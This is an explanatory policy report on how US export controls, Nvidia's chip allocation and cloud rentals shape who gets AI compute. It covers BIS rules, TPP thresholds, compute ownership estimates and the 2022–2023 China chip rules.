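# Whether regulation can constrain how cloud providers distribute AI chips

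## AI chips, cloud providers and export law

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running artificial intelligence models. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and B200 and Google's TPU. Developers of the largest models train them on clusters of many thousands of these chips wired together. Most people who use AI chips rent computing capacity, or compute, from a cloud provider and reach the chips over the internet.

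Since October 2022 the United States has used export law to influence which foreign companies and governments get AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the restrictions. BIS justified them in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) by arguing that foreign military and intelligence services could use advanced AI to speed up their planning, run autonomous military systems and watch citizens. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips, so a government that controls where the clusters go has some control over where those models are trained. The restrictions fall mainly on China, which BIS places in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS treats Macau the same way.

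Renting out AI chips complicates export controls because export law deals with items that move between countries, while a rented chip stays in its data center even when its user is on another continent.

### The path of one chip

Nvidia designs the H100 but owns no chip factory, so it relies on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The H100's foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, which uses a process called 4N, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, which documents the university's own machines. The foundry or a specialist packaging firm then joins the chip to its memory and tests it. At this stage nobody is using the H100, and these firms have custody of it, but Nvidia controls it because Nvidia owns the design and decides who may buy.

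Export rules also apply to chip manufacturing. BIS set out checks for foundries and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). These companies must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data center chips unless they can show otherwise, which makes it harder for an unknown designer to order AI chips by describing them as unrestricted.

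An H100 has to be installed in a server before it can be used. Nvidia sells its own eight-chip server, the DGX H100, and certifies servers that partner companies build with one to eight chips. A partner that buys the chips owns them until it sells the finished server, either directly to a cloud provider or to a distributor that resells it. By then, Nvidia has lost legal ownership and most of its practical control, though it can still refuse the next order. A distributor may hold the server for only a few weeks and often knows only what the final buyer has told it about itself. Diversion can start at this stage, when someone moves a lawfully exported chip to a user or country for which BIS did not license it.

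The cloud provider usually owns the server, or leases it from a financing company, and controls it for years. It decides who gets an account, how many chips each customer may use and when to cut a customer off. Many providers use colocation, in which a data center landlord leases out space, power and cooling for other companies' machines (Tan, 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). The landlord controls physical access and the electricity supply but normally cannot log in to the servers.

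The last party is the renter, the only one in the chain that uses the chip for AI. The renter neither owns the chip nor has physical access to it. An H100 can be split into up to seven partitions, so one chip could have an owner, a provider and seven simultaneous users, all in different countries. A renter can also resell its capacity, in which case the provider's customer and the user are different companies.

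A cloud provider knows who pays for its chips, how many they use and for how long, but it may not know what they compute. Tan writes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, although they have the technical means. Confidential computing, a feature of Nvidia's H100, limits those means by isolating a workload in hardware to protect its data and programs. A rule based on the customer's identity is therefore easier for a provider to apply than one based on the customer's purpose.

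Infrastructure-as-a-service is the kind of rental that matters most here. The customer rents machines, storage and networking, then installs any software it likes, including its own training code. Someone who pays for a finished chatbot also uses AI chips remotely, but cannot train a rival model on them in the same way.

Two kinds of company dominate this business. Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which sell a full range of computing services and use many AI chips themselves. Neoclouds are newer and smaller, and mainly rent out AI chips; CoreWeave is the best-known American example. A hyperscaler can turn away a questionable customer with little effect on its business, but this is harder for a neocloud that has borrowed to buy its chips and has only a few large customers. The two will therefore probably respond differently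 to the same rule.

### What BIS can regulate

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting commercial goods and technology with military uses. The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which an item passes to another party or its use or user changes within a foreign country.

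If a server maker in Texas ships an H100 to a distributor in Singapore, that is an export. If the distributor sends it on to a company in Malaysia, that is a reexport, and if that company sells it to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. A sale from the Texan firm to a data center in Virginia would not be an export, even if the buyer were a foreign company's American subsidiary. BIS had not treated renting out compute as an export either. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion.

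An obvious difficulty is that the H100 comes from Taiwan and may never pass through the United States at all. BIS reaches it through the foreign direct product rule. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a chip made abroad falls under the EAR if it meets a technical description and one of two things is true of its origins:

- It is the direct product of specified technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, such as certain chip design software.
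- It comes from a plant that is itself the product of such American technology, or that has a major component of which this is true. A major component is any equipment essential to production, testing equipment included.

The second condition is very broad, since one essential machine is enough to bring a whole factory's output under the rule. The rule once also depended on the chip's destination, but it now applies to AI chips worldwide, so BIS regulates an H100 shipped from Taiwan to Brazil just as it does one exported from California. BIS kept this worldwide scope when it rewrote its chip rules in November 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster considers a major development in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

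Whether a shipment under the EAR needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. AI chips are classified as 3A090, and computers containing them as 4A090. Some license requirements for these items depend on the destination country. Others are end-use controls, which in this report means requirements triggered by what an item will be used for or by whom, whatever country it goes to. For example, BIS states in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a company headquartered in China needs a license for AI chips even if the office receiving them is outside China. That requirement dates from November 2023.

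An export license permits a particular transaction. BIS may review applications case by case or presume that it will refuse them, and it can attach conditions to a license. Tan points out that BIS could have used such conditions long ago to limit whom a foreign data center serves, but historically it did not.

License exceptions allow some shipments to go without the license they would otherwise need. One exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), covers some powerful chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, such as graphics cards for games. The H100 is a data center chip and is far too powerful to qualify. BIS can also approve a company in advance as a validated end user (VEU), which allows the company to receive controlled items without a license for each shipment.

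Many of these duties depend on "knowledge", which the EAR define more broadly than ordinary usage does. It includes awareness of a high probability that something is so or will be so, and an investigator may infer that awareness from conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. A distributor who sells 500 servers to a month-old company with no website therefore cannot escape liability by asking no questions, but may have committed no violation if it asked and was given a convincing lie. This makes know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a seller establishes who a customer is and who owns it, important.

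Timing matters too. A chip exporter's knowledge counts at the time of the transaction, as Morrison Foerster notes, while a cloud provider may find its biggest tenant a year after the chips arrive. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote-access rule of November 2026, BIS answered this by placing a license duty on the data center's owner or operator when the use of the chips changes later. (BIS writes "SI", for Super Intelligence, where this report writes AI. An executive order changed the government's vocabulary.)

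The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the most control at the start of the supply chain, where one designer and one foundry handle nearly every H100, but at that stage nobody can say who will end up using each chip. By the time the user is known, the chip may be in its third country, with an owner who has no direct dealings with BIS.

### Total processing performance

To write rules about powerful chips, BIS needs a number for power. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which it defined in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) as

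TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate steps: multiply two numbers and add a third, the basic arithmetic of AI models. Chip makers count each such step as two operations, hence the 2. The figures they publish, in teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second), already include it. So in practice TPP is the published speed times the number of bits in each input.

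Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, typically about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Multiplying speed by bit length cancels out this difference and keeps the comparison fair. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts.

Chip makers often advertise speeds "with sparsity", which means the chip skips some of the zeros in suitably prepared data. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts only the dense speed, measured without skipping zeros, so the advertised speed can be higher than the one BIS uses.

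Nvidia lists the H100's 8-bit speed as 3,958 teraFLOPS with sparsity. According to a footnote in its datasheet, the dense speed is half that, or 1,979 teraFLOPS. Multiplying the dense speed by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same result.

Nvidia's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026) lists 36 petaFLOPS of dense 8-bit performance for a server with eight B200 chips, or 4,500 teraFLOPS per chip. At 4 bits, each chip does 9,000 teraFLOPS. Multiplying teraFLOPS by bit length gives 36,000 in both cases (4,500 × 8 and 9,000 × 4).

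The newer B300 is an exception because it is disproportionately fast at 4 bits, so its 4-bit speed determines its TPP. Nvidia lists eight B300s at 108 petaFLOPS of dense 4-bit compute, or 13,500 teraFLOPS each. The version in Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 rack reaches 15,000 teraFLOPS, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood.

| Chip | Dense teraFLOPS | Bits | TPP per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
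| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |
| B300 in an eight-chip server | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 |
| B300 in a GB300 rack | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 |

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its main threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that, and the B200's is seven and a half times. A second threshold covers smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, according to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces trade regulations. A full GB300 rack has a TPP of about 4.3 million, and the November 2026 rule applies above an aggregate of 12 million.

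TPP is a crude measure. It leaves out memory, which often determines how fast a chip runs a model. When BIS relaxed its review of some chips for China in January 2026, it set a limit on memory bandwidth as well as a TPP limit of 21,000. TPP is also a rate, so a renter with 500 B200s for two months can do as much arithmetic as one with 1,000 for one month, at half the TPP.

### Two questions and three outcomes

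The first question for the rest of this report is whether rules on AI chips change who uses the compute. Even a strict, costly rule that is well enforced at the border can leave the same people training the same models.

The second question is whether companies can reach the same result by another path. Some of these paths are lawful and some are not, and official language tends to blur the distinction. BIS announced the November 2026 rule, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), as a way to stop companies from circumventing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Yet in May 2026 Tan still described renting from such data centers as perfectly legal. The distinction matters because a government can close a lawful path by writing a new rule, but it needs inspectors, informants and prosecutors to stop smuggling.

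If a Chinese developer wants to use 1,000 B200s but is not allowed to buy them, three different things can happen. People describe all three as the controls "working", so it helps to define success precisely.

1. The chips are not shipped. Nvidia sells them neither to the developer nor to any foreign provider that would serve it.
2. The chips are shipped, but the restricted party cannot use them. A cloud provider in Malaysia installs them and turns the developer away.
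3. The restricted party merely pays more. The developer gets its compute through a reseller or a smuggler, at a higher price and with more trouble.

The third outcome, a higher price, can still limit how much compute a developer gets. If the price rises by half and the developer's budget stays fixed, it gets a third less compute. But a rich company with a strong reason to train a model can raise its budget and buy the same amount, in which case the control acts only as a tax.

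Each outcome also leaves different evidence. Customs and sales figures bear on the first, but they are easy to misread, because a fall in Nvidia's sales to China is compatible with all three. Establishing the second requires knowing who the provider's customers are, including those who go through resellers. The third shows up in rental rates and black-market premiums. Because AI chips are scarce, a B200 that Nvidia is barred from selling to one buyer goes to another, so the effect of a restriction depends heavily on who that other buyer is.

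## How scarce AI chips are divided among buyers, 2023 to 2026

Nvidia chooses the buyers for most AI chips. Demand for its chips has exceeded supply since 2023. In February 2024, when Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet could not get enough of them, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors, "We allocate fairly" (Fortune, 2024). In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was still a shortage.

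Huang said Nvidia quotes a price and keeps to it however high demand goes, whereas sellers of scarce goods usually raise prices until demand falls to meet supply. The research firm SemiAnalysis likewise says Nvidia and TSMC have barely used their great pricing power during the AI boom. Many buyers therefore value an Nvidia chip at more than its price, and they compete for a place in Nvidia's queue.

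### How the queue works

Huang described to Patel how Nvidia allocates its chips. Nvidia and its customers first forecast how many chips each customer will want, because both chips and data centers take a long time to build. The customer then has to place a purchase order, and without one, he said, "all the talking in the world won't make a difference". Nvidia fills orders on a first-come, first-served basis, except that it may serve someone else first if a customer's data center is not ready or some other component is missing.

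That exception leaves Nvidia considerable discretion, and a place near the front of the queue is worth a lot of money. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center in the United States. In the model, opening three months late costs the data center about $178 million over its lifetime, and opening a year late costs about $550 million, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. These losses are the same whatever causes the delay, so $178 million is a rough price for moving up one quarter in the queue.

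Supplying chips to finished data centers first also favors countries that build quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. If a German company and a Texan one order chips on the same day, the German company will probably be ready for them much later, so Nvidia can supply the Texan company first without a policy of favoring Americans.

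Nvidia secures its supplies by committing to purchases far in advance. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter at a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent, which implies a cost of goods sold of roughly $37 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would cover about ten quarters, though growing sales and rising costs will use it up sooner. Rival chip designers can use only the manufacturing capacity and memory that Nvidia has not already reserved. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments at $540 billion, including those to customers.

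Cloud providers ask renters for similar commitments. CoreWeave's March 2025 share prospectus describes "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays for its reserved chips whether or not it uses them. Customers typically prepaid 15 to 25 percent of the contract's value, and such contracts brought in nearly all of the company's revenue in 2024. A provider can borrow against these contracts and order more chips from Nvidia. A university or small startup that cannot commit to years of spending has to rent whatever chips are left.

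Outsiders cannot check Huang's account because Nvidia does not publish its order book. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger thezvi considers him an unreliable narrator promoting his company's interests. The policy may also be changing. Huang has since stepped down, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, is running the company for now, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal year 2028. If prices rise enough to eliminate the queue, Nvidia will lose much of its power to choose among buyers, and the richest buyers will get more of the chips.

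### Why Nvidia finances neoclouds

Nvidia has a strong reason to want customers other than the hyperscalers. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and any very large buyer can use its size to demand better terms. A neocloud cannot afford to design a chip and is too small to demand better terms. It often depends on Nvidia for its reputation with lenders as well as for its hardware. Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, an interview with the founder of that research firm, describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as funding neoclouds to create a "multipolar world".

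Nvidia invested in CoreWeave in 2023, and that August CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips to buy more of them. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy, through April 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to other customers. Lenders worried about empty data centers can now count on Nvidia to pay for the unsold capacity. Dwarkesh Patel put the value of the guarantee at up to $6.3 billion and mentioned a further $2 billion investment.

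Nvidia has also rented its own chips back from Lambda, a neocloud in which it had already invested. The deal made Nvidia Lambda's largest customer, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia strikes $1.5B deal to lease back GPUs from Lambda*. It gives Nvidia computing capacity for its own work and provides Lambda with steady revenue that helps it expand.

Huang denied to Patel that Nvidia gives neoclouds preference in the queue. He also said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's help, and that Nscale and Nebius, two European neoclouds, would not be where they are today. When Patel asked how both could be true, Huang replied that the companies had come to Nvidia with a business plan and some expertise, and that Nvidia had supplied the investment they needed to get started. Nvidia could treat all orders alike and still decide, through its investments, which companies have enough money to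 place one. Financing may well give Nvidia more influence over who gets chips than the queue does.

Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of this. The other $47.5 billion, up 195 percent, came from a category that combines AI clouds with industrial and other business customers. By these figures, sales to hyperscalers grew by about 71 percent, and the other group's share of data center revenue rose from 31 to 44 percent. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, was already shipping to CoreWeave and Nebius as well as to Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

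More buyers do not necessarily mean more independent users, because some of the chips that Nvidia sells outside the hyperscalers still end up serving them. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a data project of the research institute Epoch AI, Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and then rents them out to its own customers, and Meta has signed deals with both CoreWeave and Google. CoreWeave earned 62 percent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft.

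### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI has published the most detailed public estimates of who owns AI chips. It starts with chip makers' sales and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' reports and news coverage. To add up different chips, it converts each one into H100-equivalents based on its dense 8-bit speed. A TPU v7, one of Google's recent chips, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

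The institute's country figures come from a separate project based on customs records. 何 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that this method is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so the island's exports show where they go next.

| What the figure measures | Share of world AI compute | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by the five largest US hyperscalers | 71% | End of 2025 |
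| Owned by Google alone | About 25% | End of 2025 |
| Owned by Chinese companies | Just over 5% | End of 2025 |
| Ended up in the United States | 72% | Since 2022 |
| Ended up in the United States (new compute only) | 78% | First half of 2026 |
| Ended up in China | About 10% | Since 2022 |
| Located in the European Union | Under 5% | 2025 |

Epoch AI estimates that the combined share of the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) was 63 percent in early 2024 and has since risen. Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The figure for the European Union's share is from Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

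China's two figures differ because one estimate is based on who owns the chips and the other on where they are located, so they do not show that its share doubled. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18 percent of the world's total, but many of its chips are weak. Huawei's large data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

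The total stock behind these shares is growing very quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. At that pace, the world's total a year ago was about 40 percent of today's, so roughly 60 percent of all AI compute is less than a year old. A rule on new sales can therefore change the distribution within a year or two, even if it doesn't affect chips already installed. For the same reason, a company that misses one year's allocation falls behind fast.

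Capital spending gives some idea of who will own the next generation of chips. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters that year, or about 2 percent of US GDP. Plans have grown since. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) put planned capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together, the four companies plan to spend as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. These totals include buildings and power equipment as well as chips.

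Ownership of AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them, because OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the world's best models but rent almost all of their chips. Epoch AI assigns those chips to the cloud companies that own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five leading developers use. Another Epoch AI analysis concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. Much of that other compute runs advertising systems, search features and other companies' products.

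The general cloud market is concentrated too, though less so. Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at 29 percent in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20 percent and Google's at 13 percent. Those figures cover ordinary computing and storage as well as AI chips. Epoch AI thinks these three companies are almost certainly the largest AI clouds, but nobody publishes reliable shares for AI chip rentals alone.

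### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Hyperscalers can avoid waiting for Nvidia's chips by designing their own. Google has done this most successfully. At the end of 2025, its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) provided as much compute as almost 4 million H100s, or nearly four-fifths of its AI compute. Amazon also designs a chip, Trainium, but Nvidia still supplies most of Amazon's total AI compute, as it does for the other large hyperscalers except Google.

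TPU production has since accelerated. Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google, shipped about 800,000 in its third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI. Because the newer chips are also faster, the total compute shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is half the TPU capacity Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

For years the only way to use a TPU was to rent it from Google. That changed when Broadcom made plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic (Epoch AI, 2026). Patel asked Huang why Anthropic would choose TPUs in a multi-gigawatt deal with Google and Broadcom if Nvidia's chips were better value. Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and said that without it neither TPUs nor Trainium would be growing.

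Huang said that Anthropic needed billions of dollars when Nvidia was not ready to invest that much. Google and Amazon did invest, and in return Anthropic used their chips. Huang called this his mistake and said he would not repeat it. Since then, Nvidia has reportedly invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic.

The two men also disagreed about how much a buyer saves by avoiding Nvidia. Patel suggested that a rival chip can be considerably worse and still be worth buying, because Nvidia's gross margin is about 70 percent. Huang answered that companies like Broadcom earn about 65 percent on custom chips. At those margins, a chip that costs $30 to make would sell for $100 from Nvidia and about $86 from Broadcom, a saving of only 14 percent. This rebuts Patel's point if the two chips cost the same to make and are equally good. Huang also claimed that Nvidia's chips are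 better, and complained that the makers of TPUs and Trainium do not submit them to public benchmarks.

Google probably wouldn't keep buying TPUs if they gave it no advantage. They also give it a guaranteed supply and some bargaining power over Nvidia, which may be worth more than a 14 percent discount when chips are scarce. TPUs are a limited check on Nvidia for other buyers, because they have to adapt their software and buy from Google, which is often a competitor.

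Google's direct sales of TPUs create new work for export officials. By Epoch AI's conversion, a TPU v7 has a total processing performance of about 36,000, close to a B200's and far above the export-control threshold of 4,800, so it faces the same restrictions as the B200. While Google kept every TPU in its own data centers, no distributor or foreign buyer handled one. Direct sales give TPUs the same long chain of owners that makes Nvidia's chips hard to track.

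### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 some members of Congress tried to give American buyers priority by law. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Republican senator Jim Banks, would have required sellers to certify that American buyers had had the first chance to buy advanced chips before exporting them to China or other countries of concern. The Senate added the proposal to its version of the annual defense bill, which it passed in October 2025.

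China hawks in both parties and some of Nvidia's largest customers supported the bill. The Wall Street Journal reported that November that Microsoft had endorsed it publicly and that officials at Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff they supported it. Anthropic also supported it. All three companies need chips, and the bill would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers. Supporters argued that the United States should not send scarce chips to a strategic rival while American companies were waiting for them.

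Nvidia opposed the bill, saying that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. The company stood to lose sales. It also stood to lose control over which customers got chips first, since officials would have had grounds to ask who had ordered what and when. The White House urged Congress to drop the proposal, and Congress left it out of the final defense bill, which it passed in December 2025.

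Nvidia's main argument is difficult to reconcile with Huang's description of a shortage. If customers are waiting for chips, each chip sold to one delays the others behind it, unless it is a model that none of them want. That exception could have applied in 2025, because Nvidia had designed weaker chips specifically for China. But even those chips can use memory and factory capacity that might have gone into others, so how much American buyers lost depends on details that only Nvidia and its suppliers know.

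The bill would probably have had little effect on the queue in late 2026. Nvidia assumed no revenue from data center chips sold to China in its forecast for the quarter after October, which leaves almost no chips to redirect to American buyers. Giving those buyers priority also would not have determined who used the chips, because an American cloud company that bought them first could still have installed them in Malaysia and rented them to a Chinese developer.

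### What competition authorities did

Competition law might seem a more natural tool against a seller that favors some customers, but most of the official inquiries looked at cloud services and how easily customers can change provider.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) came closest to addressing the supply of compute. In January 2025, its staff reported on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Amazon's with Anthropic, and Google's with Anthropic. The staff found that the AI developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. They warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute and could raise the cost of switching providers. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law and proposed no remedy.

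The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of British customers' spending, and that charges for moving data out of a cloud, technical incompatibilities and Microsoft's software licensing terms were harming competition. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it set specific rules for their conduct.

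In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. A separate EU law, the Data Act, bans charges for switching cloud providers from January 2027, but neither law regulates which customers a chip maker supplies.

In June 2024, France's competition authority warned that chip makers might restrict supply or discriminate between buyers, and it raised concerns about Nvidia's investments in cloud providers such as CoreWeave. In September, Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia penalized buyers who also used rivals' chips. Nvidia said it won business on merit. Neither inquiry produced a rule about who should get scarce chips.

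The measures authorities did take could even make export controls slightly harder to apply. Lower charges and more compatible systems help any customer leave its cloud provider, including a customer that has just failed an ownership check.

### The incentive to serve refused customers

A regulator who wants to influence this market needs to deal with only a few companies. One chip designer supplies most of the chips, and five American companies own 71 percent of the compute. All of them have lawyers, audited accounts and a lot to lose. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 relied on this concentration when it offered large cloud companies approval in advance.

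The remaining 29 percent is harder to supervise, and customers refused by a hyperscaler are likely to turn to it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, earns nearly $200 million a month. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, ran about 100,000 such chips on a little over 200 megawatts, so 100 megawatts should be enough for almost 50,000. Each chip would then earn about $4,000 a month, and a customer who wants 1,000 of them would bring in about $48 million a year for the provider.

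During a shortage, a provider that refuses that customer can often rent the same chips to someone else within weeks and lose very little. If supply catches up with demand, refusing will cost the provider most of the $48 million. The present shortage makes compliance cheaper for providers, but it also makes restricted customers willing to pay more.

Nvidia could make it even easier for clouds to refuse customers. Its promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity already covers part of the loss when a customer leaves, and it could set conditions on which customers a cloud may accept in return for financing or a place in the queue for chips. By late 2026 it had set a limit on Chinese renters. But Nvidia also profits when many clouds compete for its chips, and a cloud that accepts customers others have refused will order more chips.

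## The first chip controls and the rental gap, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, cloud providers could usually rent AI chips to Chinese customers without breaking any American rule. BIS wrote its first AI chip controls, in October 2022, to stop chip shipments to China. A year later it extended them to more chips, more countries and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but it still did not restrict renting.

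### The October 2022 thresholds

Under the first rule, a company needed a license to send a chip to China if the chip met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.
- Its total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800 or more, though BIS did not use that name until a year later.

The speed of data exchange matters because the chips in a training cluster constantly pass results to one another. Slow links leave them waiting.

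Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, only just met both conditions. It does 312 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 far exceeded both.

BIS said it would review most license applications with a presumption of denial. It wrote in the Federal Register that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Some older controls applied only if an American knew that their work would contribute to a weapons program. BIS argued that such knowledge was harder to obtain because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defense industries. The chip rule avoided this problem by covering every buyer in China.

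BIS had expected about 1,700 extra license applications a year but received fewer, according to the Federal Register. Exporters probably saw little point in applying for licenses that BIS had said it would refuse.

### Nvidia's redesigned chips

The license requirement applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing down the links without changing the processor. In late 2022 it began selling a version of the A100 modified this way in China as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, followed in 2023. Engineers can recover some of the lost speed by having the chips exchange data and calculate at the same time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

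BIS responded with a new rule in October 2023. It wrote in the Federal Register that it had learned some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The new rule dropped the data exchange condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough to require a license. The rule covered both the A800 and the H800.

BIS also tried to prevent the next workaround, which was to buy a larger number of smaller chips. Cutting a chip in half halves its TPP, but it also halves its area, so its performance density stays the same. That is why BIS added the density limit of 5.92 for smaller chips. It also created a lower tier for less powerful data center chips, which covered two groups:

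- chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

An exporter could send a lower-tier chip to China without a license, but only after notifying BIS and giving it 25 days to object.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed just below the lower tier as well. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is about 2.9.

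| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Density | License for China, 2022 rule | License for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, so it is a poor chip for training. But it has more and faster memory than the H100, so it runs finished models well. BIS did not require a license for the H20 until April 2025.

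When some companies asked BIS for longer notice of new rules, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. But the redesigned A800 and H800 chips gave those buyers about a year of legal purchases.

BIS also asked chip makers whether they could build a chip that was useless for very large clusters, so that it could exempt that chip from the controls. Its example was a group of up to 256 AI chips that could communicate quickly with one another but at no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside the group. Such a limit would restrict how people could use a chip after delivery, which a threshold for shipments cannot do.

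### More countries and foreign subsidiaries

The 2022 rule was about China. The 2023 rule required licenses for three groups of countries: those that BIS associates with national security concerns (D:1), those it associates with missile proliferation (D:4), and those under a US arms embargo (D:5). Exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, for example, now needed licenses, though BIS exempted some close partners. BIS wanted to make diversion through third countries harder and singled out countries with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI. By default, it would approve applications for most of the added countries and refuse those for China, Macau and the other embargoed countries.

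Malaysia and Singapore were not on the list. A local company in either country could still import H100s without a license.

The 2023 rule also introduced the license requirement for Chinese companies' offices abroad. The requirement applied if the exporter knew the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China. It feared these companies would set up cloud servers abroad and keep training models there.

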